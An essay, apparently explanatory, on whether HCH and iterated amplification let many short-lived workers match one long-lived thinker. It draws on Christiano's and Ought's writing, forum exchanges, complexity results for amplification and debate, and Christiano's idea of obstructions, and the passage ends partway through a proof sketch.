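# Many short-lived workers or one long-running worker: the comparison behind HCH and iterated amplification

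## HCH, iterated amplification and the question of how long each worker works

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do intellectual work that people cannot do, or even check, on their own. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their operators intend), described it in a series of blog posts. First, a person answers a question with the help of several models, each of which imitates that person and works briefly on one piece of the question. A new model then learns to give the group's answer directly, and copies of it become the helpers in the next round. If the training goes well, the models come to approximate an imaginary arrangement that Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way,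 without end.

Each worker in HCH (one person, or one run of a model) handles a single piece of the task for some minutes or days, then stops, leaving only what it wrote down. People who explain HCH still often describe it as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time, which is appealing because most readers can picture what a careful person might work out in a century. Whether a vast number of short-lived workers can get as far as one long-lived worker is an open question, and much of the hope for iterated amplification depends on the answer.

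### A person with an oracle

The idea behind HCH is older than the name. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an early post by Christiano on Arbital, starts from the question of what someone could do with an extremely good prediction algorithm. If the algorithm could give the right answer to any question, its owner could ask it what a machine ought to do and then build a machine that did it. Christiano therefore needs to define the right answer, or at least a very good one, and he proposes "considered judgment".

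Suppose a person receives a question Q and spends a few days on it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also ask an oracle any other question, and it immediately returns their considered judgment, meaning the answer they would have given after spending the same few days on that question with the same oracle.

The definition is circular, and a little notation makes the circle exact. Write J for the oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Write Rᴶ(Q) for what the person answers to Q after a few days with J at hand. Rᴶ ought to be at least as good as J, since the person can always ask J and copy out the reply. J is the person's considered judgment when this extra thinking changes nothing:

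J(Q) = Rᴶ(Q) for every question Q.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may include some randomness in its answers.

Chess shows how much such an oracle can do. To answer whether white can force a win, the person lists white's legal moves and asks the oracle whether white wins from each resulting position. If the oracle says yes for any of them, white can force a win. The oracle's replies come from the same procedure, applied one move later, and a person who faces a finished game reports the result. The final answer is perfect even though nobody looks more than one move ahead. Drawn games that loop need some extra care. Christiano admitted that most questions do not divide so neatly into smaller ones.

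Christiano also asked who could use the oracle well. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child would never think to ask "How should I approach this question?" An adult with a few seconds per question would know to ask that but would still do badly, with no time to take in the reply. Christiano thought there was a good chance that an adult with a few days would avoid both problems. He did not say how much time, between a few seconds and a few days, an adult would need.

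HCH keeps the oracle but leaves out the few days. Christiano wrote the definition in January 2016 and later reposted it under his forum name as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). The post describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

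The process never gets going if Hugh passes each question along unchanged, because the copies then form an endless chain in which nobody does any work. In the comments under the post, a reader called Vaniver described a better habit, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the ones he can't. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask a separate copy to prove each one. The copy who gets the first lemma may split it again. Eventually a copy sees a proof and writes it down, and the copies pass the answers back up. Copies in different branches don't see one another's work, so the tree might prove a lemma that many branches need thousands of times.

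Even with sensible habits, more than one HCH can satisfy the definition. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would satisfy the circular definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a class of solutions if chains of questions need not end, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

The 2016 text also sets no limit on how long Hugh may think. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, argued that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings: the person h and the time t that each copy gets, not counting time spent waiting for replies. He was unsure whether any person would give superintelligent answers at t = one hour. He thought this depended on some version of factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can do hard intellectual tasks by splitting them into small parts, each of which someone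 can solve without knowing the whole task.

Cousin_it once asked about a finite version of HCH, a tree of ten levels in which each worker has one day and can ask the level below ten questions. Christiano's rough guess was that such a tree could more or less go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass one another references to long documents. He said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Counting the person at the top as the first level, the tree has about 1.1 billion workers, who together think for about three million years. Cousin_it was unsure what to make of the guess, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection in 2018.

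### One round of amplification and distillation

The HCH tree can't be built in practice because it would need a billion copies of Hugh. Iterated amplification is a way to approximate it. In a spring 2018 talk, Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition, gave one of the clearest accounts of how this works.

The round begins when a worker sees a question in what Ought called a workspace. The worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or send sub-questions to other workers. Each workspace has a budget that the worker divides among the sub-questions, which keeps the tree finite. Workers can also pass pointers, which are references to material too long to fit in a short question, such as a novel. The recipient can open this material piece by piece.

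Amplification is the step in which this worker, helped by several copies of the current model, produces a better answer than one copy would. In the first round there may be no model yet, so the helpers are people. In the smallest case, one worker has two helpers. The three together are slower than one alone, which is tolerable if the step happens only once. But if the step is repeated, with each helper getting two helpers of its own, the tree roughly doubles in size with every level and has more than a billion workers after thirty levels.

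Distillation stops this growth. The trainers collect questions and the answers the group of three gave, then train a new model to produce those answers directly. The next round again has one worker and two helpers, but each helper is now a fast model that answers about as well as the whole previous group did. If every distillation is faithful, the answers of this three-member group after thirty rounds resemble those of the tree with a billion members.

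The training has to replace whole branches of the tree at once. Ought pointed out that if a model took over 90 per cent of the individual steps, people would still have to do a tenth of an exponentially large number. Ought also said that simply imitating the group's answers would probably be too weak, and that the training would need reinforcement learning and ways of inspecting the new model's internals. It said the machine learning of May 2018 could not do this in rich domains, and it thought the training would almost certainly not work in some domains.

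The end result is a relative of HCH, but with a limit on its capability that HCH doesn't have. Christiano defined HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P. Christiano doubted that it would even match P, and was more hopeful about a version that uses reinforcement learning instead of prediction.

### Why the workers stop so soon

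The reason for short shifts in HCH is the supply of training data; the definition does not require them. A model that imitates a person's work on a question needs many examples of such work, and people can produce fewer examples when each one takes longer. A thousand people who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years can produce 120 million ten-minute samples. If each sample is instead the outcome of ten years' thought about one question, they can produce only a thousand, and none will be ready until the ten years are over.

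A developer could train a model on ten-minute samples of human work and then run it for longer. This works if the tenth year of thinking about a problem is more of the same activity as the first ten minutes, in the way that multiplying large numbers repeats the steps of multiplying small ones. But if a person's mind reaches states after months of study that it never reaches in ten minutes, the samples contain no examples of what people do in those states, and the model has to extrapolate. Ordinary text helps somewhat, because a good deal of it comes from people who spent a year on a problem before writing it up. However, a finished paper gives its author's conclusions and very little of the thinking that led to them.

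Ought limited work in each workspace to about fifteen minutes, partly to ensure that workers wrote down all the reasoning the next worker would need. When every worker is new and sees only the question, the notes and the replies, no one can build up unwritten understanding as the work goes on.

Shifts cannot shrink indefinitely, because every worker needs time to understand the task and the earlier notes before it can add anything. If that takes six minutes of a ten-minute shift, 3,600 workers contribute 240 hours of new work out of a total of 600.

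### Labour, working time and ability

A group of short-lived workers could be limited in three ways. It may have too little total labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by how long each one works. Each worker may have too little time. Or the workers may lack ability, meaning what one of them can learn and do in a given time.

We can tell these apart by changing one while holding the others steady. A task that gets 600 hours of work could be split among 3,600 workers with ten minutes each, split among 75 workers with an eight-hour day each, or given to one person for fifteen weeks. If total labour is the limit, the three arrangements should do about equally well after accounting for overheads, and all of them should improve with more hours. If working time is the limit, the 75 workers should do better than the 3,600, and doubling the number of ten-minute workers should make little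 difference. If ability is the limit, all three arrangements fail, and the task needs a better worker, since even fifteen years would not be enough for the one working alone.

In practice, a shortage of labour can turn into a shortage of working time. If each worker spends six of their ten minutes on orientation, delivering 600 hours of new work takes 9,000 workers rather than 3,600, which is still possible. But if the notes grow until reading them takes all ten minutes, no number of workers is enough. Ability and working time are also hard to separate, because a quick learner gets more out of the same ten minutes. The definition of ability therefore fixes the working time first, which classes Christiano's four-year-old as short of ability and his hurried adult as short of time.

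A shortage of labour is the easiest for iterated amplification to make up. Ought accepted decompositions that would take exponentially many workers because it never intended to run them in full. Longer working time is harder to supply because it requires longer samples of human work, which nobody can collect in bulk. A shortage of ability would be the worst of the three, because copies of a worker who cannot make progress would be stuck too.

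### Whether HCH was ever meant to equal one long-lived thinker

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged the comparison with a single long-lived person on the forum LessWrong. He was commenting on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that researchers practise alignment on models that already knew more about some subject than the people training them. Wentworth raised the case of a business owner who needs a contract and knows no law. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year would do as well as an expert, and that iterated amplification offered some hope of getting the benefit of that year. Wentworth objected that, as he understood it, the scheme simulates more people and does not give any one of them more time. Shah agreed, and said the hope was more precisely that a team of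 perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner could draft the contract as well as the expert. Wentworth then asked where anyone had got the idea that HCH would yield the same benefits as long thought, because he saw no reason to expect it.

Cotra replied with the example of someone choosing where to buy a house. There are hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of relevant features, such as safety, price and whether one can walk to the shops. One person with enough time would go through them all. If that person had enough clones instead, they could send each clone to look at one feature of one neighbourhood, have other clones combine those reports into a judgment of each neighbourhood, and eliminate neighbourhoods through pairwise comparisons until one was left.

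Cotra gave no exact figures, but invented ones can illustrate how much work the tree adds and how much time it saves. Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 12 features to check in each neighbourhood, at ten minutes a check. One buyer working alone would make 72,000 checks, which would take 12,000 hours, or six working years. The tree needs the same checks, plus 6,000 workers to summarise one neighbourhood each and 5,999 to compare two at a time, since every comparison eliminates one candidate. If those turns also take ten minutes, the total is about 14,000 hours, 17 per cent more than for the lone buyer. However, the longest sequence of turns that must be done one after another is one check, one summary and 13 rounds of comparison, which takes 150 minutes.

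In this case the tree does replace the long-lived worker, with modest overhead, because total labour is the only thing in short supply. Checking the price of one neighbourhood requires no knowledge of the schools in another, and ten minutes is enough for each check. The example also assumes that the buyer knows from the outset which 12 features matter. A real buyer who had spent two years looking at houses might discover that she minds traffic noise far more than she had supposed, and would judge every later house with that in mind. In the tree, all 72,000 checks are finished before anyone could learn this. Someone near the top would have to notice it in the summaries and have the work redone. Wentworth replied to Cotra that the example amounts to assuming that problems factor. She agreed, and said that her larger scheme needed the assumption for one particular problem, judging how good an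 AI system's proposed action is.

Christiano took a middle position. One participant had understood the hope to be that a big chain of short thinkers would divide up its goals well enough to be comparable to one human thinking for a long time. Christiano said that this was what he had in mind, "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would. He added that it is far from clear what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years, and that HCH is one attempt to define this. The comparison also does not establish that HCH is safe. People tend to assume that the long-lived thinker would keep their values, but they may not assume the same of HCH, and Christiano thought it would not be guaranteed for a real person who lived that long either.

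Adam Shimi, another participant, found that early posts presented HCH as a person's enlightened judgment, and before that as the considered judgment of someone who takes a few days. He concluded that the claim about long thought had been part of the definition from the start, but left open whether it was true. His history is right, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. The few days in the Arbital post are each worker's working time, and the long thinking was supposed to emerge from the oracle. Christiano's optimism in that post also relied on a person having those days to absorb what the oracle returned. Later versions of the scheme kept the comparison but cut the days to minutes.

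Shah used the comparison as an intuition pump, a picture that makes a conclusion easier to believe, so he did not need it to be literally true. The conclusion he cared about was that a large team of non-expert copies could together be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found that claim more sensible, but he rejected any structural equivalence between HCH and a person who thinks for a long time.

Shah's version is easier to defend, and it can be tested because it concerns only the quality of the answers. But it leaves open the question of working time. The expert in the contract example studied for years, so a team of copies that matches her must either reproduce what she learned in pieces of a few minutes each or find a way to write a good contract without it. Three years before the exchange, Ought had listed among its open questions whether work split into short pieces can match, on nearly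 every task that matters, what one person achieves by staying with a problem. It planned to test this on problems that people tend to solve only after giving up and sleeping on them, with each person limited to fifteen minutes per problem. In a similar relay experiment since then, people took short turns and continued from one another's notes.

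## What computation theory says about splitting a long run into short pieces

A relay's performance depends partly on how clearly people write notes and how fast they read them, but computation theory leaves those skills out. It treats each worker as a small, reliable machine and is used to study which problems a large enough arrangement of such machines could solve. Under these assumptions, workers who each do almost nothing can together compute anything that one long-running computer can. The theory also gives reasons to think that some long runs cannot be compressed, which is a difficulty for distillation, the step that has to keep the amount of computation manageable.

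### Calls, relays, trees and pointers

The notation comes from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. H stands for a worker who has fifteen minutes, and f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x, calls on H at most n times and returns a solution. The simplest procedure makes one call and returns whatever comes back:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what one person can solve in fifteen minutes. A relay makes several calls in sequence. Each worker receives the task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer, so a relay of three looks like this:

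f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The expression is evaluated from the inside out. The innermost worker starts with a blank note, "init", and knows that two more workers will follow. The second continues from the first worker's notes, and the outermost has no calls left, so it must write the final answer. Ought thought that such a chain was much more powerful than a single call, as long as workers can read and write the notes in the time they have.

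In a tree, each worker can call further workers. Writing Hₙ for helpers who may use at most n calls between them:

f(x, n) = H(x, Hₙ)

A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 might ask helpers for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add the replies (1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019) to get 1,761,669. Any helper can split its own question again. With no limit on n, this is HCH. Ought kept the limit because it wanted a guarantee that, for any quality of answer the method could reach, some finite amount of work would be enough. A helper that finishes early reports how much of its allotted work it used, and the worker above can use the rest for something else.

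Relays and trees both need pointers when the material is too big for one worker. A worker asked to sort a million numbers sees only "Sort #1", where #1 is a pointer to the list. The worker can open #1 to find the first number and a pointer to the rest, or pass #1 to a helper without opening it.

### Stopping the clock

A worker in a tree spends much of its time waiting for replies, so it matters whether waiting counts toward the fifteen minutes. If it does, the whole tree has to finish within the top worker's shift, and there is little point in delegating. If it doesn't, the shift is no longer short. Someone who sends four questions one at a time and waits a day for each reply works for fifteen minutes but has four days to think about the problem, and may come back with an idea that appears nowhere in the notes. Not counting the wait would therefore allow the pauses that Ought meant to exclude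 from its planned puzzle tests.

Ought preferred to stop the clock when a worker asked a sub-question and have a different person take over from the written workspace when the reply arrived. Several people might then fill one position in the tree in turn, and anything one of them didn't write down would be lost to the next. Ought also considered having the worker write a simple program in advance to combine the replies. This would remove the wait, but the worker couldn't read the first reply before choosing the second question.

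### One step of a Turing machine each

With pointers, a relay or a tree can compute anything a computer can. We can see this with a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state 4 and reads a 1, a rule might have it write a 0, move one cell to the left and go to state 7. With a suitable table, a single machine can run any program written on its tape.

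Each worker performs one step. It receives the current state and a pointer to the current cell, looks up the rule, replaces the symbol, and passes on the new state with a pointer to the neighbouring cell. Every cell has pointers to the cells on either side, so no worker needs to see more than a tiny part of the tape, and the tape can be as long as the program requires. Without pointers, the whole tape would have to fit into notes that one worker can read. A relay with notes of limited length can only be in a finite number of situations, so it would eventually stop or start repeating itself.

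Universality requires only that each worker can follow a rule for a short time, so the worker in this proof could be a clerk with a minute to spare. If someone could write down one long-lived person's thinking as a program, a relay of clerks could run it and reach the same answers, including those that had taken the person forty years of study. HCH can match a long-lived thinker in this limited sense, but someone must already have the program or find it. Ought concluded in its 2018 talk that if the framework fails on a problem, the difficulty is in finding the right program through short tasks, since the framework can run any program it is given.

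### A run of 1,024 dependent steps

A row has 200 cells, each black or white. A fixed rule produces the next row by setting each cell's new colour based on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. If a worker can update a row in ten minutes, one person would need about 171 hours to find the row after 1,024 updates.

A relay needs 1,024 workers, each of whom receives a row, works out the next and passes it on. It also takes 171 hours, and extra workers cannot reduce the number of steps, because nobody can work out row 500 without row 499.

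A tree divides the run in half. The first worker asks one helper for the row after 512 updates, then gives that row to a second helper and asks for another 512. Each helper splits its 512 updates into two runs of 256. After ten halvings, each worker has a single update to do and does it directly. This takes 1,023 workers to split questions and 1,024 to update rows. Every update depends on the one before, unlike the checks in Cotra's house-buying example, so the second half of every question has to wait for the answer to the first. If people ran the whole tree, it would therefore be slower than the relay.

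The tree helps because it is only ten levels deep, and each round of iterated amplification adds one level. In the first round, the helpers are models that can do one update, so a worker who consults them twice gets two updates. A new model then learns to give the result of both updates in one step. In the second round, a worker consults this model twice and gets four updates. In the tenth round, the worker asks the current model for the row after 512 updates, then asks again from that row to get the answer. In every round, the worker only carries a row from one helper to another. The first experiments in training models by amplification included a task of this kind in 2018.

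The difficulty is that the model the tenth round relies on has to produce the row after 512 updates in one fixed-size computation, no larger than the one that earlier produced a single update.

| Arrangement | Turns of work | Turns that must happen in sequence | Most updates in one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Tree, run in full | 2,047 | 2,047 | 1 |
| Tenth round of amplification | 3 | 3 | 512 |

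Some rules have a shortcut. If the rule moved the hour hand of a clock forward one hour at each step, a model that had learned to divide by twelve could immediately calculate that 1,024 steps leave the hand four hours ahead of where it started. For other rules, nobody knows a shortcut, and there may not be one.

### Runs that may have no shortcut

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Adding workers therefore speeds up a set of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even when the total work is the same.

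Their formal version uses a class of problems called TC, which is defined using circuits of simple logic gates arranged in layers, where all the gates in a layer work at once. A problem is in TC if circuits can solve it with a number of gates per layer that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size N, and a number of layers that grows no faster than some power of log N. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it is outside TC. Every problem in TC is also in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomially many steps. Most complexity theorists believe that P also contains inherently serial problems, but nobody has proved it, and Liu and colleagues assume it.

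Rule 110, a rule for updating rows of black and white cells, is a good candidate for a process that can't be predicted quickly in parallel. Eight cases define it, one for each way of colouring three neighbouring cells, yet with the right starting row it can carry out any computation. A fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

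A language model that answers in a single pass sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results showing that such models, given polynomial width and limited numerical precision, are in TC⁰, the part of TC with a constant number of layers. If the assumption about P is correct, no such model can be right for every starting row as the rows and runs get longer. A network can make up for missing layers with extra width, but the width may have to grow exponentially. At the extreme, the network becomes a table of all the answers, which for a row of 200 cells would have to cover 2²⁰⁰ starting patterns, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

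The distilled model can write out its working before it answers, instead of answering in a single pass. It then performs more steps in sequence and is no longer confined to TC⁰. It could simply write out 512 rows, but its working would then double in length with every round, and by the tenth round it would contain the entire chain of 1,024 updates. Training would have moved the labour from people to a machine, which is very useful, but the chain would be no shorter. Ought expected some domains to resist distillation, and this may be one reason why.

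The theory describes how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, so it cannot settle what a particular model can do with 200 cells and 1,024 updates. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a problem can be serial in the worst case while most instances met in practice have shortcuts, and that a parallel method may give a good enough approximation. Their hypothesis that mathematical question-answering is inherently serial is unproven. Applying the theory to human thought is an analogy, because a step in a circuit is one gate, while a step in someone's studies may be a new concept. The theory does help show that serial problems are an argument against a tree whose workers all start at once, without waiting for one another, and against a distilled model that has to skip the waiting, but not against a relay or a tree whose workers do wait.

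### Complexity classes for debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used complexity theory to study a related proposal, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Halving works there too, with far less work for the judge. Alice, one debater, states what the row will be after 512 updates and after 1,024. If her final row is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob, the other debater, points to one that does. Alice then gives the row at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single update, which the judge can check. The judge sees only one path through the tree, but Alice has to know the correct rows to defend them.

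For their formal result, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and showed that debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes following a process for exponentially many steps, as long as its state stays small. Amplification matches another definition of the same class, recursion of polynomial depth. If each level of a tree splits the run in half, a hundred levels could follow a run of about 10³⁰ steps.

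The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The number of statements may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. The halving protocol also requires a deterministic process. If each update involved chance, Alice could pick the outcomes so that every step looked plausible but the final row was extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues described these arguments as "analogies only". They also worried about arguments that depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. A judge can check a mechanical procedure full of unfamiliar terms, but people often reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise.

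The 2018 debate framework assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which polynomially many steps are enough, including for systems that involve chance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, the other points to a gate that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 gates. The full transcript is still about as long as the computation. A judge with very little time can therefore oversee a long run, but the debaters have to carry it out.

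*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, applies the same approach to amplification. Hubinger assumes that a person can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and that training produces a perfect model the person can consult. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for each problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which the perfect model always answers correctly.

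His first proof concerns weak HCH, in which workers exchange only plain text. Each worker receives a Turing machine's state and whole tape, performs one step, and asks a copy of itself for the machine's final answer. The workers form a chain without branches, and the answer passes back up the chain. Because each worker has to read and copy the whole tape, the tape can be only polynomially long, so the proof shows that weak HCH can solve problems in PSPACE.

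A commenter showed that workers can do better by asking shorter questions, and Hubinger's post now has a note pointing to the improved result. A worker asks which symbol is in cell i at time t instead of passing on the tape. The answer depends on the answers to a few similar questions about time t − 1, and so on back to the start, where a worker can read the symbol directly. Even an exponentially large t can be written in polynomially many digits. Weak HCH can therefore solve everything in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

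Workers in this scheme recompute the tape's contents whenever they need them instead of storing the tape, so they answer the same questions repeatedly. For a machine that runs for 1,024 steps, there are about a million different questions of the form "which symbol is in cell i at time t?". But if each question leads to three more, a tree that never reuses an answer has 3¹⁰²⁴ questions at the bottom, a number with 489 digits. Ought suggested saving every answer and reusing it when the same question comes up, which would reduce the total to roughly a million.

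Strong HCH adds pointers, which let workers hold continuing dialogues. In Ought's description, a worker creates a helper and receives the pointer @1. Sending a message to @1 returns a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the helper as it is after that exchange. The worker can continue with @2, or return to @1 and ask something else as though the first exchange had never happened. Hubinger used pointers to text, storing the tape as a chain of them. Each step then takes a fixed amount of time, apart from copying the original problem, and strong HCH can solve every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some computer program always answers correctly in finite time.

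A continuing dialogue would bring back the long-lived worker if the helper were one person who remembered the conversation. But nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it later, so Ought proposed sending each message to a new person, who would read the record of the earlier messages. The apparent long-term adviser is then a series of people, each of whom must read more than the last before replying.

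Commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about the assumptions about people. One objected that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, so nobody will build the perfect models in the proofs. They concluded that arguments for the safety of those models will not cover the models people do build. Another replied that people are not polynomial-time solvers. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is probably outside P, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits.

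A polynomial-time worker gets more time for longer questions, while a fifteen-minute worker has the same limit for every question. Complexity theory treats fifteen minutes and ten years as constants and ignores the difference between them, so we can't use these results to determine whether giving each worker a decade would make a difference.

### Cutting a run into blocks

A long run can be rebuilt from short pieces using much less memory than earlier proofs had shown. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a computer can reproduce any run of t steps on a multitape Turing machine (one with several tapes) using memory of order √(t log t). The earlier bound for these machines, which had stood for fifty years, was t / log t. For a run of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 50,000 units of memory to about 4,500.

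Williams cuts a run of t steps into blocks of b steps. To reproduce one block, the simulation needs the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the latest version of each piece of tape that the block reads. Both come from earlier blocks, which depend on blocks before them. Tracing these dependencies back gives a tree with the final block at the top and the original input at the bottom. The tree has about t/b levels, and the simulation runs about b steps at each node.

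Evaluating the tree one branch at a time, while keeping a result of size b at every level, takes about b × t/b = t memory, which saves nothing. Williams instead used a recent algorithm by Cook and Mertz that needs only about b + (t/b) log b. Setting b near √(t log t) balances the two terms. For t = 1,024, again ignoring constants, this gives about ten blocks of a hundred steps each.

Each position in the tree resembles a short-lived worker who reads a few notes, does a limited amount of work and passes on the result. The method saves memory but requires far more work, since the same block appears in many branches and the size of the tree is exponential in t/b. This could be a reasonable trade for iterated amplification, because each worker can read only so much and the scheme never runs the full tree. But the method does not remove the serial chain. Williams also reviews older general methods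 for making circuits shallower, which reduce a circuit of s gates to a depth of about s / log s. For 1,024 gates that is about a hundred layers, ignoring constant factors, compared with the ten levels one might expect from halving.

This is again only an analogy for people at work. A Turing machine's state and tape record everything that affects its next step, so a simulation can stop at the end of any block and resume without loss. A person who stops after a month leaves notes, which may omit some of what they have learned. The notes in the fast version of the tree would also be hard for a person to use. Williams remarks that the Cook–Mertz algorithm guarantees only the value at the top and that the intermediate values can be "scrambled", so a worker who read one might not recognise it as a stage of the original run.

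### Cost, errors and understanding

Universality guarantees that a relay can run a program, but it sets no limit on how long the run takes. If a worker needs ten seconds for each elementary step, a billion-step program that an ordinary computer can finish in seconds would take the relay 317 years of continuous work.

Errors are another problem. If each worker is right 99.9 per cent of the time and nobody checks the results, a chain of 1,024 workers finishes without a mistake 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds about once in 30,000 attempts. Ought recognised that amplification would have to make workers more reliable as well as more capable. It proposed keeping every workspace open after the first answer, so that later workers could improve that answer and the system could flag other answers that had relied on the old version.

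Other errors would remain even if each worker behaved sensibly. Ought worried that the whole computation might go wrong for reasons no worker could see from its own small part. It proposed a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into data, which a worker could then ask helpers to examine. But understanding a very large computation is itself a very large task. Ought conceded that a group might need to be good at solving hard problems in pieces before it could use the same method to diagnose its failures.

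Finding the right program raises a similar difficulty. Ought's talk suggested that a worker first ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then have other helpers carry out the answer. With a bigger budget for the first question, the group might choose a completely different method. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, thought amplification would be capable enough if the people who supply the training data can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. He thought it would fall short if important tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. The Turing-machine proof does not settle which case holds, because it assumes the workers already have a finished table of rules. Workers who start without the table may be able to produce it, or they may be unable to, however many copies of them there are.

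## When more workers help and when only more time or ability does

A group of clerks can run any program but may not be able to write the one it needs. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a way to state exactly which groups get stuck. He treated each worker as a policy, a complete rule for responding to any input, and asked which policies a method of amplification can reach from a given starting point.

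### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano illustrates a single amplification with a question-answering system, A, that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks A other questions and learns that solubility means the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person then replies that sugar is about six times more soluble. A could already provide the facts, and the person broke the original question into ones A could answer. Christiano writes A⁺ for the policy of answering questions in this way.

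A⁺, the amplification of A, can be far slower than A. In Christiano's example, A takes one second and A⁺ takes a day, which is enough time for 86,400 calls to A in sequence, with any number of copies running in parallel.

To compare policies, write A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that we think might arise in practice. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that we can run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can carry out. A policy C is reachable from A if

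A⁺ ⪰ C, or some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A and can reach C.

In other words, a chain of efficient policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy gives a result at least as good as the next policy in the chain. The next policy may be somewhat worse than that result, which leaves room for imperfect distillation. Christiano's ideal was to reach every policy in 𝒜 from the trivial policy that always does nothing, since a person can amplify that policy by working alone.

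An obstruction divides the policies in 𝒜 into a low part 𝓛 and a high part 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛, once amplified, is at least as good as even one policy in 𝓗. An obstruction can also be a score with a threshold. For example, if a method could take workers from arithmetic to algebra but never to calculus, then a score for mathematical level, with its threshold at algebra, would be an obstruction.

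If some policy can't be reached from A, there is an obstruction. Let 𝓛 contain A and everything reachable from it, and let 𝓗 contain the rest of 𝒜. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gave something at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable too, and would belong in 𝓛. Conversely, for any obstruction, a chain that starts in its lower set 𝓛 can never reach a policy in 𝓗.

Whether more labour is enough depends on whether the starting policy lies below an obstruction. If it lies below none, some number of rounds of amplification leads to any policy in the class 𝒜, and a group that falls short needs only more labour. Below an obstruction, more labour can't produce the policies beyond it, so someone has to change the working time, the workers' ability, the way they cooperate, or 𝒜 itself. For example, if 𝒜 contains only ten-layer networks and none of them can produce row 512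 of a cellular automaton in one pass, the chain breaks at that row, even though a tree of people would have reached it easily.

Repeated amplification also has a limit that we can study directly. Amplifying the trivial policy gives a computation that uses only a person, H. Amplifying the result gives a larger computation that, written out in full, still uses only copies of H. Christiano argued that under some simple assumptions this sequence converges to a policy he called Ω, which is very similar to HCH. Nobody can compute Ω, but amplification cannot do anything that Ω cannot do. So if nobody can design a way for copies of H to do a task together, nobody can design an amplification that does it either. For example, Christiano found it hard to see how copies who last one day and have never encountered calculus could write a good textbook on general relativity.

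### An obstruction that more time removes

Christiano also described an obstruction that he could prove. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of zeros and ones. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person, one digit per second, and have the person give the value. The amplification lasts N seconds.

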